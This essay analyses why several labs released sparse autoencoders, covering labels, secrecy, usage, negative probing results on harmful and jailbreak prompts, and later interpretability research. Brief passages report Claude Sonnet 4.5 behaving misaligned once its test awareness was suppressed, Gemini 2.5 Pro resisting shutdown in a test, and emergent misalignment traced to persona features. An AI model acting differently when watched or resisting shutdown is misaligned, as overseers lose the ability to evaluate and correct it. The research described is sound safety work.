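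Fudan's suite was the easiest to reproduce. To repeat the training, an outsider needs the training code and the text that the team ran through the language model to record its activations. The Fudan team published its code and used SlimPajama, a public collection of text. Google DeepMind used text similar to the first Gemma models' training data, which is not public, and offered a notebook that teaches the training method instead of its large-scale code. Goodfire used a public collection of chatbot conversations, but its announcement offered no training code. Publishing enough for others to repeat the work is consistent with a priority on research, but one would expect it from a university whatever its reason for the release.

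Google DeepMind did more to help users judge the quality of its autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues published scores for each one and reported where the suite did badly. Of the kinds of text they tried, the autoencoders did worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament and best on mathematics exercises. The team also found that the autoencoders worked almost as well at 16-bit precision, which halves the memory they need. It had used 32-bit precision in all its own experiments, so this test mainly helped people with smaller computers.

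Goodfire said it had tested sparsity, accuracy and steering, but its announcement reported only the two L0 values. A user with the weights and hardware that can run the model could measure the reconstruction error in an afternoon. Reproducing the steering scores would take longer, because the announcement names only a few of the behaviours and describes the prompts in general terms.

### Labels behind an API

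The latents in a downloaded autoencoder are numbered but not labelled. OpenAI's viewer shows sample passages for each one. Neuronpedia has similar pages for the Google DeepMind suites, and its pages for Llama Scope let users search automatically written explanations. Goodfire also had labels for its latents, but told readers to look them up through the Ember SDK. Goodfire's *Quickstart* for Ember told users to first get an API key from the company's platform or its support staff.

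Publishing the labels would have cost Goodfire almost nothing. In Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, the repository for the larger autoencoder, the weights are a single file of 4.3 gigabytes. The file holds two matrices of $M \times n$ numbers (width times vector length). Each number takes four bytes here and $n$ is 8,192 for this model, so

$$M \approx \frac{4.3 \times 10^{9}}{2 \times 8192 \times 4} \approx 65{,}600$$

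Goodfire didn't announce the exact width, but it is almost certainly 65,536, a power of two. At 50 characters each, 65,536 labels would take up about 3.3 megabytes as text, less than a thousandth of the size of the weights.

Lack of time or money therefore can't explain why Goodfire left the labels out. The more likely reason is commercial, because the labels made a list of directions useful to customers and brought people to Ember. Goodfire kept them even though it gave away the autoencoders, which were expensive to train. It may have wanted to keep correcting the labels, which is easier on a server than in files that people have already downloaded, but it could have published a first version and corrected that later.

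In November 2025, ten months after the release, Neuronpedia added pages and its own automatic labels for the 70B autoencoder, "by popular demand". These weren't always a good substitute for Goodfire's labels. Neuronpedia labels latent 45033 "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which combines a fashion brand, the German for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French for trees. A small Google model generated the label, and nobody had scored its accuracy. Goodfire's label for that latent may have been no better, but after Goodfire retired its API in early 2026, outsiders could no longer look it up there.

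Goodfire also removed what it called toxic features from both autoencoders before publishing them. It had done the same for Ember, filtering out latents associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could request these by email. Jailbreak researchers would probably want the removed latents most, so removing them made the release less useful for one of the purposes Goodfire named in its announcement. The removal is poor evidence of motive, though, because a company worried about either misuse or bad publicity would have done it.

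### GPT-4, Gemini and Claude

Besides labels, OpenAI withheld Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, which they trained on GPT-4. Outsiders can look at its latents in the viewer but can't download the autoencoder.

The paper does tell outsiders a lot about it. Only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead, for example. Gao and colleagues also published a formula, with its constants, for how the reconstruction error on GPT-4 depends on the number of latents $M$ and the number active at once. With 32 active latents, it simplifies to roughly

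$$L(M) \approx 1.49\,M^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

on a scale where always guessing the average activations scores 1. Going from one million latents to 16 million lowers the predicted error from 0.36 to 0.30, and no number of latents would bring it below 0.20. A group planning its own training run can learn from this that width alone won't solve the problem. OpenAI thus shared what would help others to train autoencoders but kept the autoencoder itself.

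All three readings predict that secrecy, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 and kept its design private. Anyone with the autoencoder file could have read the length of GPT-4's activation vector from the shape of the matrices, or calculated it from the file size, as one can with the width of Goodfire's autoencoder. In their table of earlier work, He and colleagues mark the ratio of width to vector length as proprietary for both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A research team would have needed permission to reveal the vector's length and had little to gain. A company keen to help outsiders would have known that they couldn't run the autoencoder without GPT-4's activations. A company interested only in sales would have withheld the file to protect its product.

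A short calculation with invented numbers shows how little the secrecy separates the readings. If a company would keep such weights private with a probability of 0.97 under the research reading, 0.95 under the community reading and 0.99 under the marketing reading, an observer who starts at one third for each ends at

$$\frac{0.99}{0.97 + 0.95 + 0.99} \approx 0.34$$

for marketing. For Goodfire's labels, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7 seem more reasonable, and with those numbers the probability of marketing rises to 0.64. That figure shouldn't simply be combined with the evidence from Goodfire's announcement, because leaving out the labels and sending readers to Ember were probably one decision.

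OpenAI's choice of what to release in place of GPT-4 is more informative. It released only autoencoders for GPT-2 small, which its researchers were already using in the paper. It could have let researchers submit text and see which latents became active, without giving them any weights. It could also have trained a suite on one of the much stronger open models that Meta, Mistral and Google had published by spring 2024. Either would have taken extra work, and the second would have promoted a competitor's model. OpenAI's choice fits the research reading best and is modest evidence against the community reading.

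Google DeepMind disclosed even less about Gemini, Google's closed commercial model. The Gemma Scope report gave no results for autoencoders trained on Gemini, and mentioned the model only because some of its training data had been used to prompt Gemma for a test. The release therefore doesn't show whether the company had trained autoencoders on Gemini, whereas OpenAI had disclosed that it trained them on GPT-4. Google looked more open mainly because it had a recent open model to work on, while OpenAI's newest open language model in June 2024 was still GPT-2. A company's releases therefore depend a good deal on its product range, not only on its intentions.

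Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had no open language model. In May 2024 it published results from autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, but like OpenAI it withheld the weights. A year later, with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), it released software for outsiders to use on other companies' open models. The software draws attribution graphs, which are diagrams that partly show the steps a model took to reach an answer. Neuronpedia hosts a free page for exploring them. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, an outside organisation.

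Neuronpedia still offered the circuit tracer in 2026, with an update from April, but there is no sign that Anthropic has released an autoencoder for any Claude model. So three companies have withheld autoencoders for their closed models, which is further reason not to treat OpenAI's secrecy as evidence of its particular aims. Anthropic's tools also show that a company without an open model can help researchers study recent open models. OpenAI could have done the same in 2024, although Anthropic took a year after its own results to do so.

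### How much outsiders used the releases

No single public measure of outside use covers all five releases. OpenAI's code is on GitHub, which counts stars (users' bookmarks) and forks (copies users make to change the code). The other releases are on Hugging Face, which counts likes and monthly downloads.

| Release | Measure | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stars and forks | 445 and 46 (March 2025) | 589 and 68 (June 2026) |
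| Gemma Scope | Likes for the main page | 162 (May 2025) | – |
| Llama Scope | Likes for the main page | – | 26 (June 2026) |
| Goodfire, 70B | Likes | 28 (February 2025) | 39 (September 2026) |
| Goodfire, 70B | Downloads in a month | 17 (February 2025) | 55 (September 2026) |
| Goodfire, 8B | Likes | 35 (February 2025) | 43 (September 2026) |
| Goodfire, 8B | Downloads in a month | 25 (February 2025) | 64 (September 2026) |
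| Gemma Scope 2 | Likes for the main page | – | 70 (March 2026) |

The later figures for OpenAI come from a copy of its project page where the two numbers have no labels, but they are very probably stars and forks.

Likes mostly measure attention. The main page for Gemma Scope had 162 likes, although it contains no weights. In autumn 2024, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, which contains the weights for the residual stream of the smallest model, had six. The two counts are from different dates, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. According to Hugging Face, most of Goodfire's likes came in the first month, when the announcement was still news.

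Downloads are closer to actual use, and Goodfire's rose over time. Monthly downloads of the 70B autoencoder had fallen to five by April 2025 but were up to 55 by September 2026, more than three times the early figure. Neuronpedia's new pages may have contributed, as may the end of Ember's API, since people who had relied on it now needed the weights. But the numbers are so small that a few people running a script every day could account for the whole increase.

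Courses and follow-up projects are better evidence that a release was useful. ARENA used Gemma Scope in its teaching material, and Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that the course would switch to the new suite. *ProbeSAE* adapts trained autoencoders for tasks such as detecting toxic text, starting from Gemma Scope for one model and Llama Scope for another. This avoided the need to train autoencoders from scratch, as Fudan had hoped its release would. Yet in June 2026 Hugging Face listed only one model, and no datasets or demos, that cited the Llama Scope paper. That count misses projects that didn't link to the paper on the site.

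Researchers also use public autoencoders to test whether the method works. Neuronpedia's collections in June 2026 included those of two benchmarks, SAE Bench and AxBench. According to AxBench's subtitle, "even simple baselines" beat sparse autoencoders at steering language models. Google DeepMind had requested this kind of comparison when it asked outsiders to use fair baselines.

These figures don't show why an institution released its autoencoders. Gemma Scope had the advantages of a polished demo and a small model that runs on a home computer. Goodfire's larger autoencoder needs hardware that most students don't have, and until 2026 customers could use it through Ember without downloading anything, so it could have been heavily used despite few downloads. Even if an institution could have predicted how people would use its release, that is at most weak evidence that it wanted that use.

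Repairs and additions by an institution's own staff are better evidence of its aims, because they require a continuing commitment of staff time. By late 2024, Google DeepMind's staff and other contributors had made 206 changes to the repository for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. They had added experimental autoencoders for the model's embedding, the stage that turns tokens into numbers, and reorganised folders. Some of this was ordinary tidying after a launch, so the number of changes matters less than how long they continued.

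Neuronpedia loads OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders from a copy in Joseph Bloom's Hugging Face account. Bloom had his own set for the same model, and by hosting this copy he helped keep OpenAI's version easy to use too.

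## What Google DeepMind did after Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had high hopes for sparse autoencoders when it made the first Gemma Scope, but much lower hopes by the time it released the second. In April 2024, three months before the first suite came out, Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In 2025 the team published disappointing results and cut back its fundamental research on the method. That December it announced a broader change of direction and released its largest suite yet.

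The April 2024 update collected small studies that weren't ready for a paper, including several attempts to improve the method itself. In one, the team kept a trained autoencoder's decoder but replaced its encoder with a search for the best latent activations on each input, so that it could judge the learned directions separately from the encoder. Autoencoders trained with a high L0 learned better directions than those trained with a low one, even when the search could use only a few latents at a time.

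A team with these goals needed autoencoders on larger models for its own work, so the first suite can't have been only a service to outsiders. The team would probably have trained some of its 400 autoencoders anyway. The second suite is harder to explain by the team's own needs, because the team had changed its mind about the method before that suite came out.

### A test on harmful prompts

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how far it reduced reconstruction error at a given L0. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it later called this a tactical error, because nobody could say what a slightly lower reconstruction error would allow a researcher to do. The team eventually compared the autoencoders with a simple, widely used method on a practical task.

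Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, published the results in 2025. The task was to recognise prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful, including prompts containing a jailbreak that got the model to answer.

The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and wrapped some dangerous text in innocuous requests, such as counting its words. This gave 4,046 training examples. Another 3,850 examples were out-of-distribution, meaning that they differed systematically from the training data, as new tricks would differ from those a real filter had learned from. They came from other collections and used jailbreaks and wrappings that weren't in the training set.

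The competing method was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation vector $x$ by a learned weight and adds up the results. A sparse probe does the same with an autoencoder's latents, but uses only $k$ of them. The two scores are

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad s_k(x) = \sum_{i \in K} v_i\, f_i(x) + b$$

where $K$ is the set of chosen latents. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Each vector has 3,584 numbers, so the linear probe had nearly as many weights to set as it had training examples. One would expect such a probe to pick up accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues thought a few meaningful latents would be less prone to this, so they predicted that sparse probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

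The sparse probes did worse than the linear probes. Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Linear probes scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did worse out of distribution.

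It is unclear how much worse the sparse probes did than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution examples. Smith and colleagues called them "distinctly worse" in their summary, but wrote in the detailed results that using five or more latents largely closed the gap, though a small one generally remained. The linear probe did better by both accounts, but someone who read only the summary would probably imagine a larger gap.

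The team also checked whether the training data had put its autoencoders at an unfair disadvantage. For the first Gemma Scope, it had trained the chat-model autoencoders on general text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. It now retrained some from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others, which means training the existing ones a little further. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probes.

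Part of the remaining gap came from information that the autoencoders lost. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the model's own, its out-of-distribution score fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and by 0.039 with fine-tuned ones. If the score was 0.999 before, a fall of 0.048 would bring it to about 0.951, and the probe would rank about one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round instead of one in 1,000.

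The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to treat questions as safe. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final test, which presumably helped the linear probes too.

### What the result was worth

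Smith and colleagues compared their findings with parallel work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who tested sparse probes on a wide range of datasets. Sparse probes rarely performed best, and they had an advantage only on data with many wrong labels or possibly very few examples. They did better when one latent closely matched the concept and worse on subtler tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find accidental patterns in data, but showed that researchers could find such patterns by looking at the passages on which a linear probe was most active. This somewhat weakens the question-mark discovery as evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful.

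Other groups had reported poor results on steering and on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. Apollo Research had found that linear probes detected deception better than autoencoders did. But researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse when they took each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt.

Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, objected that the harmful-prompt test didn't isolate the quality of the autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than a linear probe, because the test measured whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. Another commenter noted that a model's internal concept of harm may differ slightly from the one used to label the prompts. A linear probe can learn the labellers' concept directly,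 while a sparse probe has to build it from concepts the model already uses.

Smith and colleagues had considered similar explanations. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, or the autoencoders might have missed or blurred the relevant concepts. In the first case, the method could work as intended but still be of little use for this task.

The objection weakens the experiment as evidence against sparse autoencoders, but the team hadn't relied on that experiment alone. In the exchange with Marks, it argued that several practical tests had failed, that flaws in the method kept appearing, and that the few successes seemed contrived or were all about discovering things. Team members also disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved.

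Smith and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. For judging Google DeepMind's priorities, the team's decision to publish these views matters more than whether they were right. Like the team's later admission on the forum, it is evidence against a promotional aim. Researchers do give some credit for candour about failure, and a moderator of the forum LessWrong featured the post partly because it reported negative results. But that credit was for the researchers' judgement, and the post made the tool look worse.

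The team stopped giving priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, such as designing better variants, but kept them as tools and could still have good reasons to release them. Smith and colleagues still recommended them for exploring unexplained failures in a model and for finding faults in a dataset. They also thought future research could be valuable if it addressed known weaknesses instead of further reducing the reconstruction error.

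### The pragmatic turn and its critics

In its strategy post of December 2025, the team applied the same lesson to all its work. It was turning from reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems, and would now measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which are practical tests on today's models that stand in for the eventual goal.

Its opening example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, but it was unusually good at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one. In 2024, the Google DeepMind team would have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make this kind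 of steering easier.

The team expected people to suspect that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google. It denied this, said it had a lot of autonomy, and noted that Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, all outside AI companies, had argued for a similar approach. The denial is weak evidence because a team under pressure would probably say the same. The outside support is better evidence because Google's wishes can't explain why those three held the view.

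Some of the new work was useful to Google. The team had looked for strange behaviour in records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, and Google's safety report on that model briefly discussed the findings. It had also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down in a test, and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused the model. But if managers had been pressing the team to help Gemini, it would probably have dropped a large public suite for Gemma and spent the time and chips on work like this, so the release of Gemma Scope 2 gives the denial some support.

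Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders, defended the older ambition four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that researchers were making plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful descriptions of how networks compute, and that really understanding a model's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on inside it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) responded to both sides. It credited the pragmatists with grounding their work in actual behaviour but said that each position lacked something.

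Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on the strategy post that scientists can rarely predict how a fundamental discovery will be useful. He said Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its expected effects, least of all within ten years. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the negative results, disagreed with Ngo's wider criticism of the field and argued that most progress in the world comes from incremental approaches. Yogesh complained that interpretability research has overhead that simpler methods don't, so if researchers judge it only by whether it beats those methods, the projects that survive will be those with good scores, whether or not they explain anything.

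The team conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs. When it asked itself whether it was just giving up, its answer began with "Maybe?" It said its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do, and it wanted some of the field to continue with it.

Specialists can evidently disagree about the pivot on scientific grounds. That makes a commercial explanation unnecessary, though it doesn't rule one out.

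### Why release a second suite?

The team said it released Gemma Scope 2 to give the community a useful tool. Outsiders might also suspect that the team was finishing a project it had started, or that Google wanted the suite to help the Gemma brand. These explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Service to outsiders | New work on the suite after the team's own interest faded, shaped by what other people study | Methods from 2025, and more tools for chat models and for tracing computations |
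| Finishing existing work | Training mostly complete before the negative results, an older design and few additions | Training code and much of the method carried over from 2024, but many additions |
| Value to the Gemma brand | Release near the model's launch, bold claims and a permanent place in the marketing of Gemma | Release nine months after the launch, bold claims and a page among Google DeepMind's models |

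The explanation that the team was finishing existing work depends most on when training began, and the methods in Google DeepMind's technical paper are the best available clue to that. For example, the team fine-tuned the base-model autoencoders for the chat models, as Smith and colleagues had recommended after their failed test. It also used a modified version of a penalty from the same negative-results post. Latents that are active on a large share of all tokens are often hard to interpret, and the penalty discourages them. With a strong version, the team could eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

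The team also fine-tuned a few autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions, using a refinement that another researcher, Adam Karvonen, published in March 2025. Gemma 3 came out that month, so the main training runs probably began in 2025, around the time the negative results appeared or later. However, Google's staff may have had access to Gemma 3 before its release, and the team knew its own results before publishing them. It could have started the new suite in February, for example, while it was still deciding what to do about the method.

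The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025 but cites a preprint from October, so the team must have revised it later. Unless the date is left over from a template, much of the training and evaluation was complete by mid-September. By the time the team announced its new strategy in December, it may have had little left to do except prepare the files and documentation. In that case, what needs explaining is why the team continued the work through the spring and summer.

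The suite also needed new engineering. Google DeepMind wanted to include tools that cover several layers at once, and it planned to build them from finished single-layer autoencoders to save training time. Joining the autoencoders together produced many duplicates, because latents in different layers often represented the same concept. The team therefore developed a procedure that started with the earliest layer, chose some latents, marked the most similar latents in later layers as already covered, and moved on to the next layer. The team could have skipped this work if it had only wanted to release what it already had.

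Google DeepMind may have done some of that engineering for its own benefit. In the paper, it wrote that it was less excited about new autoencoder designs but interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour. In the strategy post, the team advised researchers who already had trained cross-layer transcoders to treat them as a standard tool. It could expect to use the suite itself for circuit analysis and debugging. But its projects were increasingly about Gemini, and it would hardly have needed coverage of every layer of ten models for occasional experiments on Gemma.

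In the paper's abstract, the team also described the suite as a response to a surge of work that used sparse autoencoders to study models and trace circuits. Research that outsiders did with the first suite had encouraged the team too. Again, one would expect the team to write this, but it is more credible because the paper's list of open problems reflects the team's new doubts. One of those problems is finding practical tasks on which outsiders can compare sparse autoencoders with simple methods, which had just outperformed them in this kind of comparison.

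How much the release favours the community reading depends on the date of the training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most of the training took place after the team had lost interest, and that a full second suite would then have a probability of 0.15 under the research reading, 0.6 under the community reading and 0.3 under the marketing reading. From equal starting points, the community reading reaches

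$$\frac{0.6}{0.15 + 0.6 + 0.3} \approx 0.57$$

If most of the training was already finished and publication took little extra work, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 might be better guesses. The probability of the community reading is then only 0.43. That reading ranks first in both cases, but 0.43 is close enough to one third that other evidence could easily change the ranking.

The brand explanation best explains how Google presented the suite. Google DeepMind ended the announcement with links to its Gemma pages. In July 2026, it still had a page for the tools alongside its models, where it praised "state-of-the-art" training and didn't mention the team's doubts. The page gives visitors a reason to think well of Gemma, but like Google's 2024 blog post for developers, it is weak evidence of why the company funded the work.

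Branding explains the company's approval of the suite much better than it explains why researchers spent part of 2025 on it. The team could have made the tools for outsiders and for some later use of its own, while the company could have approved them because openness about Gemma looked good.

### Tighter rules on publication

Google DeepMind was becoming less open about other research at the same time. On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) said the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) added that the rules imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required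 several approvals.

According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. All four accounts depend on one newspaper report, so their agreement doesn't make the claims more certain.

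If these rules also applied to Gemma Scope 2, somebody had to argue for the release and several people had to agree. That would make it a somewhat stronger sign of Google DeepMind's priorities than a release from a company that publishes everything. But the rules also favour this kind of release, because tools for an open model reveal little about Gemini and make Google look transparent. If the team had found something embarrassing about Gemini with the same methods, outsiders might never have heard of it. The suite is therefore poor evidence that Google DeepMind as a whole gave openness a high priority in 2025, even if the interpretability team did.

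The negative results are a similar case. They reflected badly on a method rather than a Google product, and the linear probe that performed better was applied to a Google model. Rival laboratories could use the results to save money by not repeating the experiment, but the company evidently tolerated that much disclosure.

The rules may also have made public releases more valuable for hiring. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reported figures from the research firm Zeki showing that Google DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter rules had weakened one of the company's main attractions. A team that can still publish a large open suite is more attractive to join than one that can't, so recruitment might have been one reason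 to approve the release. But Fortune published the figures in August, eight months after the release, and nothing connects them to the interpretability team specifically.

### Into 2026

The argument about ambitious interpretability started again in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay claiming that most neurons in modern language models have one main function and that researchers had misread the old evidence for superposition. If he is right, much of a model would be readable without sparse autoencoders. That would weaken part of the original case for them but improve the outlook for reverse-engineering.

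IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quoted Nanda as calling Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi collected reactions that ranged from talk of a historic moment to much less enthusiastic responses from interpretability researchers, including Gao. Nanda's comment gives no sign that he wanted to return to the goals of April 2024, and it suggests that the team still had doubts about full reverse-engineering after the release of Gemma Scope 2.

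## What OpenAI, Fudan and Goodfire did after their releases

OpenAI, Fudan and Goodfire continued their interpretability research after publishing their autoencoders, but OpenAI shared less of it for download than the other two. Goodfire shared the most at first, then stopped uploading trained models in August 2025 while its research output was growing.

### OpenAI: more research, no second suite

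Sutskever and Leike were among those who worked on the 2024 paper but left OpenAI before it came out. Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team but did not end this line of research. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, continued to work on interpretability there, as did Dan Mossing, who is listed first on Transformer Debugger.

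OpenAI also kept using sparse autoencoders. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is about how training a model in one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, may make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. OpenAI's researchers used autoencoders to look for what had changed inside the model, and linked the behaviour to latents that represent a kind of character, or persona. This was close to the monitoring that the company had planned in 2024. There is no sign that OpenAI published these autoencoders.

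Gao, Mossing and four colleagues then tried to make autoencoders less necessary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron could affect only a few others. They found that this made activity in the residual stream sparser. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to prevent superposition during training, but found that their neurons stayed polysemantic.

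To find the circuit for a task, they removed parts of the model until they were left with the smallest set that could still do the task. In the weight-sparse models, these circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. A circuit with 1,600 connections in a dense model would shrink to about 100, few enough to draw on a large sheet of paper. They also tried removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. This second test is needed because a model may have several circuits that could each do the task alone, and finding one of them wouldn't explain how the model normally does it.

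OpenAI's products run on dense models, so the team also looked for a way to connect weight-sparse models to dense ones. It trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one and joined them with "bridges", linear maps that convert the activity of one into that of the other. The team trained for good predictions whichever mixture of dense and sparse layers the text passed through. Like an autoencoder, a bridge turns dense activity into something easier to read and back again, but here the readable version belongs to a working model.

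This time outsiders could study the model itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined one of these models, trained on computer code, and found that a large share of its nonzero weights could each have a meaning of their own. The same was not true of Pythia-70m, a small dense model used as the control. OpenAI's second public contribution came about a year and a half after its first and again accompanied a paper, as expected under the research reading.

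OpenAI's conduct in August 2025 is harder to reconcile with the community reading. Until then it had no modern open-weight model to make autoencoders for, but that month it published gpt-oss-20b and a larger model. Within days Goodfire put an autoencoder for layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b on Hugging Face. The file's name includes "Hackathon", so a few people probably made it in a day or two. OpenAI had far more computing power and knew the model far better, but there is no sign that it has released a suite for either model.

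OpenAI could argue that a model designed to be readable, which nobody else was offering, was more useful to outsiders than another suite of autoencoders. Outsiders already had Gemma Scope and Llama Scope by the end of 2024, and by the spring of 2025 Google DeepMind's own team doubted that better autoencoders were worth pursuing. This is a reasonable case for the work on sparse circuits, but a weaker defence of releasing no suite for gpt-oss, because a modest one for the 20B model would have taken very few of OpenAI's resources and would not have delayed the other project.

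### Fudan: a reasoning model, then attention

Fudan's interpretability researchers, part of a group called OpenMOSS, trained their next suite of autoencoders, Llama Scope R1, for a model built from Llama 3.1 8B, the model Llama Scope covers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained the new model on text written by its reasoning model R1. It released both in January 2025, along with other smaller models trained the same way.

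With both sets, a researcher can look for latents that appear only in the reasoning version, such as one that is active when the model backtracks after an error. A latent found in only one set may have arisen by chance in training, so the researcher can run both autoencoders on both models and check whether the supposedly new latent is ever active in the old model.

In April 2025 the group turned to attention with *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), whose first author, Zhengfu He, was also the first author of Llama Scope. An attention layer consists of a few dozen heads. At each token, a head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens with the highest weights. Heads are hard to interpret for much the same reason as neurons. One head may do several unrelated jobs, and several heads may share one job. Zhengfu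 He and his co-authors call this attention superposition.

Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, replaces the few dozen heads with thousands of much simpler ones, only a few of which are active at any token. Each simple head writes along one fixed direction. In simplified notation, the layer's output at token $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{h \in K_t} z_{h,t}\, d_h, \qquad z_{h,t} = \sum_{s \le t} a_{h,t,s}\,(v_h \cdot x_s)$$

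Here $K_t$ is the set of active heads, $d_h$ is the direction along which head $h$ writes, and $z_{h,t}$ is how strongly it writes. $z_{h,t}$ is the sum, over tokens $s$, of how far the activity $x_s$ points along a second direction $v_h$, weighted by the head's attention weights $a_{h,t,s}$.

In the earlier sentence "The currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo is the", suppose a Lorsa head that detects Japan has a reading of 5 at "Tokyo" and 0 everywhere else. If it gives "Tokyo" an attention weight of 0.9 at the last word, then $z = 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and the head adds 4.5 times its "Japan" direction there. The head's attention weights show that this information came from "Tokyo". An autoencoder on the attention output would also show a Japan latent at the last word, but not where the information came from.

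Lorsa filled a gap in Llama Scope, the group's first suite, which had transcoders to stand in for the MLPs but only autoencoders for attention. With a readable stand-in for attention as well, a researcher could in principle follow a computation through whole layers. The Lorsa heads included cleaner versions of some known types, such as induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and successor heads, which go from an item such as "Monday" to the next one. The results also agreed in many ways with those from autoencoders. The group published the code and the weights.

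Many of the parameters in the first Lorsa models were dead. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to how training starts. The outputs of an attention layer stay mostly within a smaller part of the space available to them. If that part has $r$ dimensions out of $n$, a direction chosen at random has on average only $r/n$ of its squared length inside it, which is about a quarter if, for example, $r = 1{,}000$ and $n = 4{,}096$. A latent that starts out pointing mostly outside this part gets low readings, rarely becomes active, and so never gets the training that would improve it.

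The proposed remedy is to initialize every direction within the part of the space that the layer uses. For Lorsa, the starting attention weights were also copied from the original heads. Both the number of dead parameters and the reconstruction error fell, with no other change to the training. The remedy was designed for autoencoders on attention outputs, which make up 64 of Llama Scope's 256 networks, so anyone retraining the suite today would have reason to use it.

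Fudan's later conduct fits a mixture of the research and community readings. The Lorsa release is what one would expect from academics pursuing their own research, since they need publications and reviewers like papers with code and weights. Llama Scope R1 is better evidence that the group, which had nothing to sell, was serving its field. Applying a known method to one more model brings little scientific credit, though R1 was the most discussed model of early 2025, and tools for anything connected with it were likely to get noticed. The group's additions to its first suite after release, such as links to Neuronpedia and SAELens, also support the community reading, because such work doesn't lead to publications. Nothing here supports the marketing reading beyond the ordinary wish to be cited.

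### Goodfire: Ember's first year

Goodfire had investors and a planned product before it had released anything. When it announced $7 million of seed funding in August 2024, it said its tools would let developers debug AI models, and it compared editing a model to brain surgery. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The press release also quoted Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee who later joined Goodfire, as saying that there was a critical gap between frontier research and practical use and that Goodfire's team was the best placed to close it.

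| Date | Funding | Lead investor | Main product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | In development |
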